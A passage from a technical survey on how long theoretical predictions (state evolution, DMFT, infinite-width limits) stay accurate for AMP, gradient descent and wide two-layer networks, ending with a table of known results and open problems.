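**State evolution.** From there, the ordinary recursion predicts the algorithm's progress. For δ between 0.5 and about 1.13, the recursion converges to a fixed point, and the final overlap rises to 0.92 as δ approaches 1.13. Above 1.13 there is no positive fixed point, so s keeps growing and the algorithm reaches any accuracy short of perfect recovery in on the order of log d steps. The achievable overlap therefore jumps from 0.92 to 1 at δ ≈ 1.13.

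No method can achieve weak recovery of a Gaussian signal below δ = 0.5, and the best known threshold for accurate recovery with AMP is δ = 1.13.

Between the two thresholds, the theorem's predictions stay accurate for about d^(1/3) steps because errors contract. The factor that multiplies an existing error depends on the Bolthausen ratio, which is the mean squared slope of the algorithm's function divided by the function's mean square. At the fixed point, this ratio equals the slope of the state-evolution recursion, which is below 1 because the fixed point is stable. New errors still accumulate, so the gap between s² and its predicted value can grow like t/√d, up to logarithmic factors. At t = d^(1/3), the gap is about d^(−1/6).

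The logarithmic factors make the guarantee useless at ordinary sizes. The horizon is a constant times n^(1/3)/log²⁰ n, and if the constant is 1, it exceeds a single step only for n above about 10¹⁵³. The result matters because it shows that the horizon grows as a power of d. The evidence at practical sizes comes from simulations, which matched the predicted final overlaps for both Gaussian and ±1 inputs, although the proof requires a Gaussian matrix, whose distribution is unchanged by rotation.

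### A start inside the right region

Gradient descent can skip the search phase if it starts from a spectral initialization. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* follows training beyond a fixed number of steps by assuming that, after a constant number of steps, the run enters a region where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and stays there with high probability. Gradient descent then shrinks the distance to its final point by a constant factor per step.

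This contraction extends a bounded-time theorem to the end of training. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the starting distance is 1. After 44 steps, the run is within 0.01 of its final point, and the DMFT solution is within a similar distance of its limit. By the bounded-time theorem at t = 44, the two agree once d is large enough, so their endpoints also agree, up to these small errors.

The paper proves that the DMFT solution then converges exponentially, and that its time-free equations give the distribution of the final weights. For a strongly convex loss, the required region is the whole space. For noiseless phase retrieval with enough examples per feature, it is a small ball around the teacher's weights, if the loss excludes examples with very large labels or predictions.

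### Finite networks close to infinite ones

In the infinite-width theory, deviations arise because a real network has only N hidden units. Glasgow and colleagues follow each unit of the finite network and a partner that starts from the same weights but moves as in the infinite network. If eᵢ is the gap between the two, then for small gaps

deᵢ/dt = Dᵢ eᵢ − (average over j of Hᵢⱼ eⱼ) + new errors

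The local Hessian Dᵢ describes how unit i's velocity changes with its own position, and Hᵢⱼ describes how that velocity changes when unit j moves. Finite width adds new errors of order d^(3/2)/√N, and finite data adds new errors of order √d/√n, both up to logarithmic factors.

The standard estimate assumes that Dᵢ amplifies the gap at its maximum rate throughout training. But a unit stuck near zero overlap moves slowly, and its velocity is then also insensitive to its position. Suppose the information exponent is k and the unit's overlap α with the teacher grows as dα/dt = α^(k−1). Two units with slightly different starting overlaps follow the same path a moment apart, so the gap between them is proportional to their speed. Between times s and t it grows by a factor of

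(αₜ/αₛ)^(k−1)

For k = 4 and d = 100, the overlap rises from about 0.1 to 1, so the gap grows at most about a thousandfold. The escape takes a time of order 100, and at a constant amplification rate of 1, the gap would grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³ over 100 units of time. Glasgow and colleagues prove a general form of the smaller bound by bounding the local Hessian by a constant times the velocity divided by the overlap.

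Errors can also grow through interactions between units. One unit could amplify an error as it escapes and pass it on to a unit that hasn't escaped yet, which would amplify it again. A long chain of such units would make the error grow exponentially, even if no single unit amplified it by much. The theorem therefore assumes average stability, meaning that a small shift in one unit has an average effect of at most order 1/T on units still far from the teacher, where T is the training time. This assumption holds in the paper's main example because those units point in many different directions and escape at different times.

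The theorem assumes that the loss is locally strongly convex near the teacher's hidden units, so that each unit there is drawn back towards the teacher. The pull may weaken in proportion to the remaining error. The average gap can still increase. For example, if 20% of the units near one teacher unit have shifted by the same small amount, training corrects the network's output by pushing all the units back equally, which displaces the other 80%. The proof therefore tracks both the average gap and a measure of the units' common shift.

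Under these conditions, and some symmetry and regularity assumptions, the two networks' outputs differ by at most a polynomial in d and t divided by √min(N, n). The main application is a single-index teacher with an even function and k ≥ 4. The student's units use the same function as the teacher and keep a fixed length. Training then takes a time of order d^((k−2)/2), which is much longer than log d.

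The theorem requires d^(13k) hidden units and d^(11k) examples. At k = 4 and d = 100 this means 10¹⁰⁴ units, more than the standard exponential estimate requires. With all constants set to 1, the polynomial requirement is smaller only when d exceeds about 300. As with AMP, the theorem establishes how the requirement scales, and the practical evidence comes from simulations. In every case Glasgow and colleagues simulated, including cases that violate their assumptions, the squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as 1/N. They looked for a counterexample among teachers with a few hidden directions and didn't find one.

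Their assumptions exclude k = 2, because all the units then escape at about the same time and average stability fails. They believe a refined version of the condition would cover this case.

The fixed length of the weights matters more fundamentally, because without it the infinite-width prediction can be wrong for real networks. If the lengths can change and a unit's output scales with them, an infinitely wide network can learn by greatly enlarging the few units that happened to start with a good overlap. At k = 4 and d = 10,000, it would learn in a time of order 100, using a fraction of roughly 10⁻⁴³ of its units. No real network contains such a unit, so a network of realistic width needs a time of order 10,000.

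### Adding noise, and what it costs

Adding Gaussian noise to every update can also stop deviations from growing, because it makes the influence of the past decay. If that influence decays at rate c and deviations arise at rate b, they settle at about b/c, however long training continues. Glasgow and colleagues report that earlier work proved such a uniform-in-time bound for wide two-layer networks, assuming that a log-Sobolev inequality holds uniformly.

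However, c may be extremely small, because noise takes exponentially long to carry the weights over a high barrier. As Glasgow and colleagues put it, the assumption moves the exponential dependence into the runtime. Fan and colleagues' results for Bayesian linear regression show that the runtime doesn't always have this dependence.

Results for noiseless training avoid this drawback but need detailed conditions on the teacher. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that a very small amount of noise might help when many units come extremely close to a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

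### The case that remains open

None of these results covers multi-pass SGD on a non-linear network with random starting weights, n proportional to d, and times that grow with d, because each relies on something missing there. Martingale bounds need fresh examples, and Han's bound needs n/d to grow. The guarantee for wide networks needs far more data than features, and a spectral start skips the search from random weights that would have to be explained.

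The AMP results come closest to describing gradient descent over longer times, because a change of variables turns gradient descent into AMP. But the resulting algorithm applies a function of all its earlier iterates at each step, whereas Chen and colleagues analyze only functions of the current iterate. Their contraction in the last phase also comes from a function chosen to be optimal for the task. With small batches, a proof would also have to handle the random times at which SGD draws each example.

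Han says it is an open problem to find the conditions under which DMFT stays valid for gradient descent over long times. Chen and colleagues leave open the exact thresholds for other gradient-based methods started from random initialization.

| Result | Model and algorithm | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues | One hidden direction, online SGD | Any polynomial in d | A fresh example at every step, suitable learning rate |
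| Han | Single-index model, full-batch gradient descent | Up to n¹⁰⁰ steps | Large n/d, limited error growth during the search, then contraction |
| Li and Wei | ±1 vector in a noisy matrix, AMP from a spectral start | d steps, up to logarithmic factors | Gaussian noise, λ above 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Noiseless phase retrieval, AMP from a random start | About d^(1/3) steps for n/d between 0.5 and 1.13; order log d above 1.13 | Gaussian inputs, optimal AMP functions |
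| *Learning single index model with gradient descent* | Single-index model, gradient descent from a spectral start | Until convergence | The run soon enters and stays in a region of positive curvature |
| Glasgow and colleagues | Wide two-layer network, gradient flow | Polynomial in d, until the teacher is learned | Local convexity, average stability, polynomial width and data |
| Earlier work on noisy training | Wide two-layer network, gradient descent with added noise | All times | Uniform log-Sobolev inequality; the runtime may be exponential |
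| No known result | Non-linear network, multi-pass SGD from a random start, n proportional to d | Bounded time only | – |
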